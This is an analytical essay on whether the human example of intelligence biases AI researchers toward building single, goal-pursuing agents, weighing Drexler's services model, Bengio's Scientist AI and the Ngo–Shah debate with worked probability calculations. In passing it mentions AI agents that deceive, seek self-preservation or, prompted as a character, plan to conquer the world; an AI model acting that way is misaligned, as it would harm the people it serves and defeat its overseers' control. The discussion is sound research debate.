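# Whether the human example biases AI researchers toward designing single, goal-pursuing agents

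## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Humans are the only undisputed example of general intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) say that humans are the "textbook example" on the usual view, though they think apes presumably have general intelligence too. People usually picture a human mind as one individual pursuing its own goals. Some writers argue that this picture has led artificial intelligence (AI) researchers to expect, study and build general AI in the same form.

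A laboratory could use AI to look for a cure for a disease in two ways. In the first, it builds an artificial scientist with the goal of finding a cure. The artificial scientist reads the literature, picks a protein to target, designs molecules and orders tests. When the tests fail, it revises its plan and carries on for months, keeping the same memory and goal. In the second, the laboratory uses a pool of separate systems. One searches papers for proteins linked to the disease, another proposes molecules that might bind to a protein a chemist specifies, and a third checks test results for errors. People set each task and decide what comes next, and each system stops once it has returned its output. Both approaches might produce the same drug. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, would call such a pool general AI if its parts could together do biomedical research, theoretical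 physics and other work of that order. According to the bias argument, researchers think first of the artificial scientist because it resembles a human one.

### Terms

An agent is a system that chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve some goal. Agency comes in degrees. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say it depends on how intelligent a system is, how goal-directed it is, and what it can do in the world (its "affordances"). They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but have no affordances.

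Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, explains "goal-directed" as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. For an observer, a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict its behaviour is to suppose that it is steering toward some outcome. If the laboratory's reagent supplier goes bankrupt, anyone can predict that the artificial scientist will look for another supplier, even without knowing its code. The system that checks test results will do nothing, because no results arrive.

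A unitary agent is one agent with one set of goals, as opposed to a group or a system of separate components. It need not run on one machine. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI, unlike a human, could run as many copies of itself as the available computers allow, and a thousand copies with a shared goal might still count as one agent. A person nearly always has one body, one memory and one set of goals, so we rarely have to ask which of these makes someone an individual.

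Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a very wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better, though definitions differ. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), an AXRP podcast interview, Ngo measures AGI against human performance. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) includes the pursuit of complex goals in its definition, but no comparison with humans.

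Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human traits to something that is not human. Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, describes doing this himself. He had trained as a computational astrophysicist and had written equation-solving programs for years without thinking of them as learners. Then he ran a small neural network that gradually improved at adding binary numbers, and found himself cheering it on. His enthusiasm dropped somewhat when he rebuilt its arithmetic by hand in a spreadsheet, but it came back when he showed the program to students two years later. One person's reaction to a toy program is weak evidence about how laboratories choose designs, but it suggests that knowing how a system works does not fully protect against anthropomorphism. The bias argument concerns a less obvious form of the habit, in which researchers assume human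 traits without reacting emotionally to the system.

The human template is the assumption that intelligence takes the form of a persisting individual with its own goals. If it affects researchers' judgments, it does so through their priors, meaning how likely they think something is before weighing the evidence at hand. Suppose one researcher starts at odds of 9 to 1 that the first AGI will be a unitary agent, and a colleague starts at even odds. Both then read a result that is three times as likely if AGI will take some other form. The researcher's odds fall to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, and the colleague's fall to 1 to 3, or 25%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, and they still disagree only because their priors differed. Bias means giving the human template more weight than the evidence supports. Learning something from the human case is not in itself bias, and neither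 is starting at 9 to 1 if there are good grounds for those odds.

### Four claims in one

The bias argument runs together four claims, and they need separate names.

- The origin claim: AI researchers took the idea of the agent from the human case.
- The overweighting claim: they give the idea more weight than the evidence supports.
- The influence claim: the extra weight changed what they built or studied.
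- The cost claim: the result was worse than the alternatives would have been.

The origin claim is the easiest to support, and people in the field support it themselves. Bengio and colleagues write that AI development has for decades pursued both intelligence and agency with human cognition as its model. This is one sentence of testimony in a summary, not a history, but Bengio helped develop the methods now in use. Hawley calls the earliest conceptions of AI anthropomorphic, citing Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organiser wanted human-like intelligence in a machine. But he also notes that machine learning, the approach behind nearly all current systems, grew up mainly within cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and owed less to attempts to simulate human thought.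 The origin claim therefore fits the field's ambitions better than the history of its methods.

Even a complete proof of the origin claim would leave the other three claims open. Suppose the laboratory with the artificial scientist has kept its founding memo, which contains an instruction to build the system to work the way the laboratory's best chemist works. That settles the origin claim for this laboratory. If the laboratory also tried the pool and found that the artificial scientist reached good molecules in half the time because nobody had to carry results from one system to the next, then it gave the human example no more weight than it deserved. If the laboratory never tried the pool and simply assumed that a single mind would do better, but its only customer had already ordered an autonomous product, then it did overweight the human example, but the mistake didn't change what it built.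 If the assumption did decide the design, but the pool would have been slower and no safer, then the human example influenced the design without making the outcome worse.

The claim that following the human example has drawbacks is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires comparing existing systems with alternatives that may never have been built. Bengio and colleagues argue that human-like agency could reproduce and amplify harmful human tendencies such as deception. That would be a drawback, but we could attribute it to the human example only if we knew that a system without agency could have done the same work.

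### Goal pursuit and individuality

The human example combines two properties, being a single individual and pursuing goals, and each can exist without the other. An ant colony pursues goals without being a single individual. When its nest is damaged, the colony moves its brood and repairs the walls, though no ant has a plan of the nest. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025), a survey of possible routes to AGI, cites insect colonies as a precedent for societies of artificial agents that divide the work to reach an overall goal.

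Scientist AI, a design that Bengio and colleagues propose as a safer alternative to agents, is an example of individuality without goal pursuit. It would be one system with one understanding of the world. A model would generate theories to explain data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. Its designers would train it to explain events, not to bring them about. A chemist could ask which of two molecules is more likely to shrink a tumour and get back two probabilities. The design also excludes persistent loops, internal or external, so Scientist AI would be unified as a human being is but would lack a human's continuity. It is still fairly close to goal pursuit, since its designers concede that a user could turn it into an agent by asking what to do to reach some goal and then feeding back the result of each action.

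| | Pursues goals of its own | Pursues no goals of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Single individual | The artificial scientist | Scientist AI |
| Many parts | An ant colony | The pool of separate systems |

Together, the pool and the people who run it do pursue a cure, but the goal belongs to the people.

Critics of the template often reject only one of its two parts, the single agent or the pursuit of goals. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) rejects the old forecast of "a single, titanic mind" and predicts that intelligence will grow out of many interacting agents, but it does not dispute goal pursuit. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* recommends societies of agents partly because, on its account, human cognition is itself a product of interacting modules and brain regions. It thus uses the human example to argue against the single agent. Taking humans as a model leads to the template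 only if researchers picture a human as a single, goal-pursuing agent, and evidence that they look to the human case does not by itself show that they hold this picture.

### Builders and forecasters

The claim of bias concerns two groups, people who build AI and people who forecast its risks. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) criticises the builders. It calls much of what companies sell as "agentic AI" a facade, and warns that uncritically pursuing the agent framing may obscure more fundamental principles of intelligence. Its definitions make this criticism hard to test. It defines an agentic system as one that gives the impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, and a non-agentic system as a tool that gives no such impression. A company could therefore make a product agentic by giving it a name and a chatty manner, without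 changing what it does, so a count of agents under this definition would partly measure marketing.

Drexler mainly criticises the forecasters, who tend to analyse advanced AI with the rational-agent model. This model comes from economics and describes an idealised decision-maker that always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Bias among builders would show up in their designs, budgets and abandoned alternatives, while bias among forecasters would show up in the scenarios they think worth analysing. If companies build unitary agents out of habit, a forecaster who predicted unitary agents will be right, even if she predicted them for the same poor reason. Her accuracy would not show that the builders were unbiased, nor would their habit show that she was biased. Forecasters might also spend years on a kind of system that nobody goes on to build, in which case the bias wasted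 their time but did not affect the builders.

### Human-like on purpose

Choosing to build a human-like machine is different from assuming that machines will be human-like. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) use "anthropomorphic bias" for the default assumption that an arbitrary AI system will behave in some ways like a human being, and "anthropomorphic design" for giving a specific system important features in common with the human mind. They favor such a design for an AI that learns human values by watching people. The AI must start from a rough guess about those values, and Sarma and Hay would base the guess on the emotions that mammals share. It might then learn from fewer examples and do less harm while learning. Other researchers can check this reasoning, whether or not the design would work. Hawley mentions a more everyday reason, that people may find a human-like robot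 more intuitive to use, for instance in elderly care. The number of human-like machines is therefore little evidence of bias unless we also know why their designers made them that way.

The bias that Sarma and Hay describe is also narrower than the one in dispute. They have in mind mostly the malevolent machines of Hollywood films, and they respond that an AI might have any goals at all. This still assumes that the AI has goals. That is no fault in their paper, because they chose to write about autonomous agents. But it shows how a careful writer can stop assuming that an AI has human motives and still picture it as an agent that pursues goals, like a human.

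### The counterfactual test

Evidence supports the claim if it suggests that researchers would have favoured agents less without the human example. If they would have favoured agents just as much, the example may have suggested the idea, but researchers kept pursuing it for other reasons.

A usable version of the test is whether the laboratory would still build the artificial scientist if customers, jobs, money and data stayed the same, but researchers no longer treated a human mind as the pattern for general intelligence. Removing humans altogether would also remove the customers, the jobs they want AI to do and the writing that language models learn from, so no conclusion about bias could follow.

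Bengio and colleagues accept that the idea of building agents came from the human example, but they give several reasons why researchers might pursue agents even without it. They note that many of the tasks people perform require agency, and they list profit, national security and competition between companies and between countries among the forces behind the race to build powerful agents. They also list psychological factors, but they focus on motivated reasoning, which leads developers to believe what suits them about the risks and has nothing to do with picturing AI as a person. They come closer to saying that the human example influences design when they suggest that well-meaning people might give an AI a goal of self-preservation because they would like to deal with a more human-like entity, but they give no example of anyone doing so.

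Language models complicate the test further because they learn from human writing and may pick up human goals and ways of thinking from it. A system can therefore be human-like even if its builders never assumed it would be.

Nobody can rerun the history of AI without the human example, so the evidence has to be indirect, and its strength depends on how much better it fits one answer than the other. A textbook that defines AI as the study of agents is weak evidence, since it might have been written that way in either case. It would be much stronger evidence if a laboratory built both the pool and the artificial scientist, found the pool better, and still went ahead with the artificial scientist, provided that no customer had insisted on it. An experiment could test the claim more directly. Half of a group of experts would read about human minds and half about insect colonies, and then all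 of them would choose among several designs with the same stated performance. A difference between the two groups' choices would be an effect of the human example, at least for choices on paper. The experiment would have to vary separately whether a design pursues goals and whether it is a single agent, because either could explain a preference for the artificial scientist over the pool.

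## The argument that models of rational agents keep a human template

In a section of his 2019 report, Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that the rational-agent model is implicitly based on humans. He reasons that minds evolved to guide organisms through life, and that intelligence evolved because it made minds better at this. The only high-level intelligence we know is one aspect of human minds, he says, so people naturally think of intelligence as something that a mind has. Popular culture goes further and portrays AI as an artificial mind much like our own.

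Researchers who study the control of advanced AI set human psychology aside and treat the AI as a rational agent pursuing a goal. Drexler argues that they leave out human values and cognitive limits but keep the role of the human mind, a central place for something that decides what to do. He calls this place a "mind-shaped slot".

The model's arithmetic shows what goes and what stays. For each action *a* open to it, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome *o* by its probability and adds up the results:

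EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the artificial scientist can run only one of two experiments. The first has a 30% chance of a result worth 10 and the second a 50% chance of a result worth 5, and failure is worth nothing. The totals are 3 and 2.5, so it runs the first. This calculation isn't specific to humans, since U could count cures or paperclips. But it involves one set of probabilities, one scale of value and one choice, so it is easy to picture all three belonging to a single decision-maker, which the pool of separate systems doesn't have.

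Drexler concludes that the rational-agent model is too narrow to describe intelligent systems in general, but he also shows that its formal conditions are very loose. A system that never acts satisfies them, and a program that only translates texts can't violate them, however much it knows about the world. These points can both be right, and together they suggest that the human template comes less from the mathematics than from what people add to it. They imagine that the agent acts in an open world, changes over time and has preferences about what happens after its task ends. Drexler notes that computer systems need not do any of this. A researcher who used the formal model without these additions would keep very little of the human template.

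### Five biological assumptions

Drexler would rather think of AI as a product of research and development, and he contrasts such products with what evolution makes.

| | Evolved intelligence | Engineered AI |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Separate organisms | Systems of components |
| Source of new abilities | Gradual evolution | Research and development |
| Source of new instances | Birth and growth | Copying a file |
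| Basis of learning | One individual's experience | Pooled training data |
| Transfer of knowledge | Teaching and imitation | Copying the model |
| Skills it must have | General skills for living | Skill at a particular task |
| Measure of success | Reproduction | Usefulness for a purpose |
| Self-modification, continuous existence, acting in the world for its own ends | Necessary | Optional |

"Optional" in the last row means that developers can build these properties in if they want them. Drexler's complaint is that people who study the future of AI often take them for granted. He lists five assumptions about advanced AI that he considers biological in origin:

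1. It exists as an individual, when it could be a system of coordinated components.
2. It learns from its own experience, when it could learn from data pooled from many sources.
3. It develops by modifying itself, when developers could build and update it.
4. It exists continuously, when a computer could start it up on demand.
5. It pursues goals in the world, when it could perform specific tasks.

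Only the fifth is about goal pursuit. The first and fourth concern being a persisting individual, and the second and third concern how a system gains its abilities. A system can pursue a goal without having all the others. A self-driving car, for example, has a limited kind of goal because it steers toward a destination, but it can learn from the driving of a whole fleet and receive updates from its manufacturer.

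Drexler also objects to an assumption about individuality alone. He reports that people in informal discussions of AI safety widely assumed that several rational agents working together could count as one. But someone who deals with several agents can take a proposal from one and ask a rival to criticize it. Modeling them as a single agent rules out that possibility from the start.

The list offers little evidence that other researchers make these assumptions. Drexler says that the assumptions are common "though far from universal", but names nobody who makes them. Readers who know the field may recognise them, which is some support, but the list doesn't show how many researchers held each assumption in 2019, or how firmly.

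### Minds as a small cluster

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who was Drexler's colleague at Oxford, had already warned against expecting an AI to resemble a person. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes human minds as a tiny cluster in a vast space of possible minds. Drexler replies that this still assumes too much, because everything in Bostrom's space is a mind. He says that minds are themselves a tiny cluster in a larger space of possible intelligent systems.

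We can't infer from the size of a cluster how likely anyone is to end up in it. Nearly all the shapes a factory could cut from sheet steel would make useless wheels, but factories make round ones because they are trying to make something that rolls. Likewise, whether AI developers end up with minds depends on what they are trying to make and what works.

Drexler grants that others have argued persuasively that mind-like superintelligence is an attractor, meaning that development tends to arrive there from many starting points, whether or not the designers intend it. But he thinks that many highly capable systems lie outside its basin of attraction (the set of starting points that lead there), including pools of services that could together do almost any task. His reasons are that we can describe such systems and that they resemble the AI of his day. These reasons are enough to show that agents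 are not the only possibility, but they leave open how many projects would drift toward agents once their developers had competitors.

### What a concept's ancestry can show

Drexler gives good support to the claim that models of rational agents originated in the human example, but this leaves open whether researchers give that example too much weight. Besides tracing the model's ancestry, he points out that AI researchers since Turing have looked to childlike learning as a natural route to human-like abilities. He also says that the practical value of these abilities drives much of the research, which is a reason to pursue them that doesn't depend on bias. He disputes the step from human-like skills to human-like goals. He argues that an AI could use curiosity and imitation to learn any number of limited tasks without acquiring anything like a person's life goals.

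To show that the human origins of rational-agent models lead researchers to give agents too much weight, Drexler also needs the premise that something other than an agent could do the same work about as well. If nothing else could, researchers are right to expect agents, wherever they got the idea. The most useful tests of his argument therefore come from people who doubted that AI services could compete with agents. Their objections are mostly about engineering and hardly mention anthropomorphism.

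### Whether services could do the work

In his summary of Drexler's report, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One possible task is to create a new service. A collection that includes a service for this can extend itself to any task that comes up, so the collection is general even though each service is limited. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, explains the appeal of this design in *Book Review* (2019) by noting that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, whereas engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines.

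The safety researcher Richard Ngo doubted that mental work divides neatly into separate services. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he used writing that piece as his example. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations and wide background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay. He accepted that an AI could have modules, but he thought a system whose modules humans had to specify or understand would be less competitive than one that learned its own internal divisions. People also reuse the same mental faculties for most tasks, so he expected developers to save effort by merging services that need similar faculties.

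Ngo summed up his objection by saying that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. If an AI does the combining by allocating other services across long, complicated projects, it will need a broad understanding of the world and may itself become the goal-pursuing planner that Drexler hoped to avoid.

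Drexler replies to this kind of objection that efficiency favours specialists. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and he expects AI developers who want to keep costs down to strip out abilities that a task doesn't need. Shah was unconvinced. He thought deep learning, the method behind most current AI, had shown that a system trained as a whole eventually beats one assembled from hand-designed parts. He therefore expected services to come first and unified systems to replace them once there was enough data and computing power. Drexler answered by email that unified agents look simpler only because their mechanism is hidden. This exchange is about whether AI systems will be unified, which doesn't settle whether they will pursue goals. A translation system can be trained as a whole and still pursue no goal beyond the text it is given.

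Alexander's doubts bear more on goal pursuit. He wondered whether trial and error in simulated worlds, the most obvious way to produce broad reasoning, would tend to produce agents, as evolution did. He also asked how far anyone can separate thinking from agency. A person working on a hard problem decides what to read, whom to ask and which part to tackle first, and systems that can make such choices might eventually outperform those that can't. He suspected that people would face pressure to build agents because services would be less effective.

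In the discussion of Drexler's report, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. Shah answered that Drexler wouldn't call this a worrying kind of agent, because its aim would depend on what the user asked for and people could inspect the plan before it was carried out. Dai was imagining a user in a hurry who skips the inspection. His example suggests that a few services may be able to pursue a goal without a unified mind if someone connects them.

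Dai has another argument for expecting a single agent. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, he suggests that AIs could merge into one coherent agent by combining their utility functions, which no two humans can do. He is therefore unlikely to have drawn the idea directly from the human example, though Drexler could reply that giving an AI a utility function already models it on a human mind. Ngo argues in *AGIs as collectives* that a collective AGI is likely to be less goal-directed than an equally intelligent single AGI because its members may pursue different goals, but he adds that competition among them could make the group more goal-directed.

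A researcher who had never treated the human mind as a pattern for AI could still make most of these arguments. If they are sound, expecting agents is not a bias. To establish that it is, Drexler would have to show that services could compete with agents, and in 2019 neither side had a system of either kind with anything close to general ability.

### Whether the assumption changed anyone's work

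Ngo, one of Drexler's critics, agrees with him about the bias. One of Ngo's reasons for thinking that the first strongly superhuman AGI will be an agent is that humans think in terms of individuals with goals. Even if an equally good approach did without a single goal-directed agent, he writes, "researchers will be biased against it". This is a prediction about the people who will build AGI. Ngo also treats the human example as legitimate evidence about what AGI will be like, but that inference doesn't depend on the bias.

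Shah thought this reason was weak. He said most of the researchers he knew, including those who worked on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding successful behaviour), thought about their systems far more concretely than as "an agent with a goal". He also pointed to expert systems, which apply rules written by hand and were a large part of AI for years. Ngo replied that reinforcement learning as a whole was an example of the bias. He said he would drop the objection if most AI researchers took the prospect of AGI from supervised learning (training a system on examples with known answers) as seriously as AGI from reinforcement learning.

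Few people in this debate say what would change their minds, but the condition is not a reliable test of bias. Shah answered that researchers had good technical reasons to doubt supervised learning, mainly that it seemed to limit a system to human performance. A gap between the two expectations could therefore come from evidence about the methods rather than from bias. If the gap closed, that would be just as hard to interpret. Language models acquire much of their ability by predicting text, without acting in the world. If researchers now take that route seriously, either the bias was never strong or a striking result overcame it.

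By the time Alexander finished his *Book Review*, the services view seemed like common sense to him. This worried him, because he hadn't thought of any of it when he read Bostrom's book in 2014. He had even read some earlier discussions of "tool AI", meaning AI that answers or computes without acting on its own, but hadn't taken them in. We would expect this if thinking of AI as an agent made it harder to consider other kinds of AI. But Alexander suggests another explanation, that the idea may have seemed too abstract when he had fewer real AI systems to think about. He ended without a firm view for or against the services view.

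In 2023, Drexler wrote explicitly that the habit of equating superintelligent AI with a superintelligent agent had received disproportionate weight and had skewed alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Research did lean toward agents in 2019, when Shah estimated that one person was working on Drexler's services model and tens to hundreds on agents.

Focusing mostly on one danger can still be sensible if it is much greater than the other. Ngo argues this by calculating that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. If agents are the more likely source of catastrophe, safety researchers may do more good by making slight progress on agents than by nearly solving the problem of services. The head count supports the influence claim only for someone who already thinks the danger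 from agents was overrated.

In the same review, Drexler also criticized research groups that he said hoped to create unitary superintelligent agents while warning of their dangers. He wrote that he knew of no persuasive argument that such agents would be more valuable or safer than the alternatives. He named intellectual inertia, institutional inertia, "convenient anthropomorphism" and bragging rights as poor reasons for increasing the risk of human extinction. Anthropomorphism is only one of the four, and he didn't say how much of the blame it deserves. A laboratory could seek bragging rights without picturing AI as a person.

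### Language models

By 2023 Drexler also accepted that language models had significantly weakened, though not defeated, his argument that a unified system would be harder to build than a collection of services. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had expected, and considered it likely that someone would develop them, even though services had made them less valuable.

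*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), a retrospective by a reader who still agreed with much of the 2019 report on "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), identifies the same gap. Its author had understood the report to describe developers training a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, but acknowledged that Drexler may not have meant this. That picture left out foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A commenter on the retrospective went further and saw AI heading toward one huge system that acts as a unified entity.

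The commenter conflates a single model with a single agent. One copy of a language model can translate a contract while another looks for a bug in an unrelated program, and the two don't need to share a memory or a purpose. So language models are evidence against Drexler's expectation of many specialised systems, but they don't by themselves show that AI will take the form of a persisting individual with its own goals. Drexler made a similar point in 2023, observing that general abilities can support narrow roles and that untuned language models have no goals of their own. But he still saw a danger, because the same models had learned to imitate people and, with the right prompt, could play an AI that plans to conquer the world, or in effect become one.

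### Why AI need not inherit drives

Drexler has since developed the evolutionary half of his argument in *The Resource Frame* (2026). He contrasts a "creature frame", which leads people to expect that any capable AI will pursue its own goals and try to preserve itself, with a "resource frame", in which intelligence is a pool of abilities that people can combine and direct. He argues that evolution selects whole organisms, and every living thing descends from an unbroken line of ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation comes before everything else. Developers instead select parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), model designs and training methods. They keep whatever does well on the tasks they care about, without considering whether a particular system survives.

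Drexler compares the result to domestic animals, which people bred for usefulness and docility. The comparison only partly supports his argument, because a sheepdog is still an individual with wants of its own. He could reply that dogs inherited those wants from wolves and that AI has no such ancestors. But he acknowledges that language models have a similar inheritance, because they imitate the writing of people who wanted to stay alive and gain power. He considers behaviour acquired this way easier to change than an evolved drive, since it depends on context and training. He claims only that survival drives don't arise by default, and accepts that reinforcement learning or a poor choice of design could produce goal-directed systems.

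Drexler then argues that the burden of proof falls on his opponents, because they need to show that every sufficiently capable AI will become a dangerous autonomous agent, while he needs only one workable design that stays under control. This is a fair reply to someone who calls agents inevitable. It does little to support the charge of bias, because a forecaster can believe that safe alternatives exist and still think it likely that companies will build agents. To show that she is biased, Drexler would have to show that she overestimates that likelihood.

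In 2019 Drexler mostly blamed the concept of the human mind for this bias, but in the later essay he blames our experience of living creatures in general. If he is right, a researcher could stop using humans as the pattern for AI and still expect a single, self-preserving agent, because other animals, such as wolves, also fit that description.

### The 2025 critique of the agent paradigm

In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Jesse Gardner and Vladimir Baulin argue that definitions of agents often borrow from models of human economic behaviour or thought, for example by assuming that an agent chooses rationally or acts for reward. They say researchers often adopt these assumptions without asking whether artificial systems need them. They also argue that words such as "belief" and "planning" add no detail to a description of what a neural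 network computes, and warn that these words may tempt researchers to engineer vague mental states instead of improving the mathematics.

Their best example is active inference, a theory in which agents perceive and act to reduce surprise. Programs based on it represent beliefs and preferences explicitly. Gardner and Baulin note that under certain assumptions the theory is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning, but that the explicit beliefs can make it less efficient to run. If so, using human-like concepts has a measurable drawback. But reinforcement learning is also a way of training agents, and the one Ngo singled out as the product of bias, so comparing the two methods doesn't show whether to build agents at all.

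Gardner and Baulin also object that some formal definitions of an agent are broad enough to include thermostats and even soap bubbles. That is a real defect, but it is in tension with the charge of human-centredness, because a definition that includes soap bubbles keeps almost nothing of the human mind.

Gardner and Baulin mapped the literature and report that the most influential current debates centre on criticism of human-centred thinking, and that a gap persists between this theoretical work and what engineers build. The gap may exist because engineers ignore the critics out of habit, or because the critics have not yet given them anything better to build. Gardner and Baulin advise against abandoning agent designs before anyone has thoroughly tested a replacement, because an established design may serve purposes that its critics have overlooked.

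## How much one example of general intelligence can show

Rohin Shah wrote in 2019 about why people might expect AI systems to be goal-directed. Humans, and perhaps animals, are the only generally intelligent agents we know of, he noted, and they seem to pursue goals. He thought this was some evidence that the agents we build will do the same, but hardly any, because it is a correlation with a sample size of one.

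How much a reasonable person should infer from one case depends on what she already knows about where the case came from. Two short calculations show how much this matters.

### Two calculations

The first uses the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. If *s* out of *n* trials have succeeded, the chance that the next one will succeed is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

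To apply Laplace's rule of succession here, we treat each general intelligence as a trial, which succeeds if that intelligence pursues goals. With no cases, the rule gives a 1/2 chance that the next general intelligence will pursue goals. Humans are one success in one trial, which raises that chance to 2/3.

The rule assumes that an unknown share of general intelligences pursue goals, and that every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely at first. Finding one goal-pursuer makes higher shares more likely, because a population in which 80% pursue goals is four times as likely to yield a goal-pursuer as one in which 20% do. Averaging all the shares, weighted by their new probabilities, gives a 2/3 chance that the next general intelligence found will pursue goals. Reaching 95% would take 18 goal-pursuers in a row.

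The second calculation compares two hypotheses. On one, generality requires goal pursuit, so every general intelligence pursues goals. On the other, generality doesn't require it, but evolution produces goal-pursuing creatures 95% of the time anyway, because creatures that don't seek food or mates leave few descendants. Someone who starts at even odds then considers that humans pursue goals. This was certain on the first hypothesis and 95% likely on the second, so her probability for the first becomes

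(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.513

The human case has moved her from 50% to about 51%.

Laplace's rule gives the probability that the next general intelligence will pursue goals, and the second calculation gives the probability that it must, but this difference explains little of the gap between their results. Suppose she also thinks that, if generality doesn't require goals, developers are as likely to build a general AI with goals as without. Considering humans then raises her forecast that the first AGI will pursue goals from 75% to 75.6%, whereas Laplace's rule raised the same forecast by 17 percentage points.

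The two calculations differ mostly because they make different assumptions about where the cases come from. Laplace's rule treats humans and the first AGI as two draws from the same population. The second calculation attributes the human result to evolution, and AI developers mostly use other methods.

The rule is also meant for someone who knows nothing except the count. Laplace used it to work out the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it had risen every day for 5,000 years, but noted that the figure would be far higher for anyone who understood what regulates the days. With humans, too, we know more than the count, including a good deal about how we came to want things. Someone who ignores this and applies the rule anyway should also apply it to our other traits, which would give the first AGI a two-thirds chance of needing sleep.

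The second calculation depends almost entirely on the 95%, which is an assumption and not a measurement.

| Chance that evolution produces goal pursuit even if generality doesn't require it | Probability that generality requires it, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 100% | 50% |

The human case would be strong evidence if evolution could easily have produced a general intelligence without goals but didn't. Evolution keeps whatever survives and reproduces, so it is hard to believe that it could easily have produced one. The lower rows of the table are therefore more plausible.

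Similar reasoning applies to individuality. Natural selection acts mostly on separate organisms, so we would expect evolved intelligence to belong to individuals whether or not general intelligence has to. The human example is also less clear on this point, since groups and firms may have general intelligence too.

### Whether animals enlarge the sample

Shah allowed that the sample might be larger for someone who counts many animals as intelligent. He mentioned octopuses, whose evolutionary history and nervous system are very different from ours. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimate in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately from us. Crows last shared an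 ancestor with us about 300 million years ago, and one named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

Shulman and Bostrom wanted to know how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. These animals are useful evidence on that question, but much less useful on whether intelligence requires goals. Suppose, generously, that ten lineages separately evolved general intelligence and all pursue goals. Laplace's rule then gives an 11/12, or 92%, chance that the next such lineage will too. In the second calculation, the probability that generality requires goals rises to 63% if the lineages pursue goals for independent reasons, but stays at 51% if they share one reason, because they then count as a single case.

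A shared reason seems likely, since the wormlike ancestor presumably already moved toward food and away from harm, and its descendants had to keep doing so. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar problem with eyes, which developed in many lineages and differ widely in anatomy but all use opsins, proteins the common ancestor already had. Even octopuses share our need to get around, find food and mate, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, but evolution put none of these pressures on AI.

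Animals also vary too little to show whether general intelligence requires goals. Testing this would require comparing intelligences that have goals with intelligences that don't, but even animals with very little intelligence seek food. Their behavior shows that a creature can pursue goals without being generally intelligent, but it isn't evidence about whether the reverse is possible. Shah concluded that the evidence from evolved creatures should make us more wary of using evolutionary search to create AI, but it did not make him much more confident that all good AI systems must be goal-directed.

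The history of flight shows how a larger sample can still mislead. Shulman and Bostrom quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted that birds, bats and insects flew before people built heavier-than-air aircraft. He was arguing that AI is possible, and the comparison supports that claim well. But birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately, and they all flap their wings. An engineer in 1850 could have cited three independent lineages as evidence that flight requires flapping, which is a better sample than we have for general intelligence. Aeroplanes have wings but don't flap them. Since every flying animal had wings and flapped them, the engineer would have needed a theory of lift to work out which feature to keep.

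### Whether it matters who is asking

Shulman and Bostrom's main concern is an observation selection effect, which arises when an observer's own existence guarantees part of what she observes. Every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The same may be true of goals, if only beings that pursue goals would ask whether intelligence requires them. Anyone who asks would then be certain to find at least one goal-pursuing intelligence, herself. Since this was certain on both hypotheses, it is not evidence for either, and her 51% falls back to 50%. Laplace's 2/3 falls back to 1/2, because the one trial could not have failed.

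Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer should reason as if she were a random member of a class of observers. If the class contains only beings who ask the question, she assigns the first hypothesis 50%. If it also contains general intelligences without goals, she had a 5% chance of being one of them under the second hypothesis, which brings her back to 51%. Under the self-indication assumption, she should favour hypotheses on which more observers like her exist. If both hypotheses imply the same number of general intelligences, there are 100 goal-pursuers under the first for every 95 under the second, which also gives 51%.

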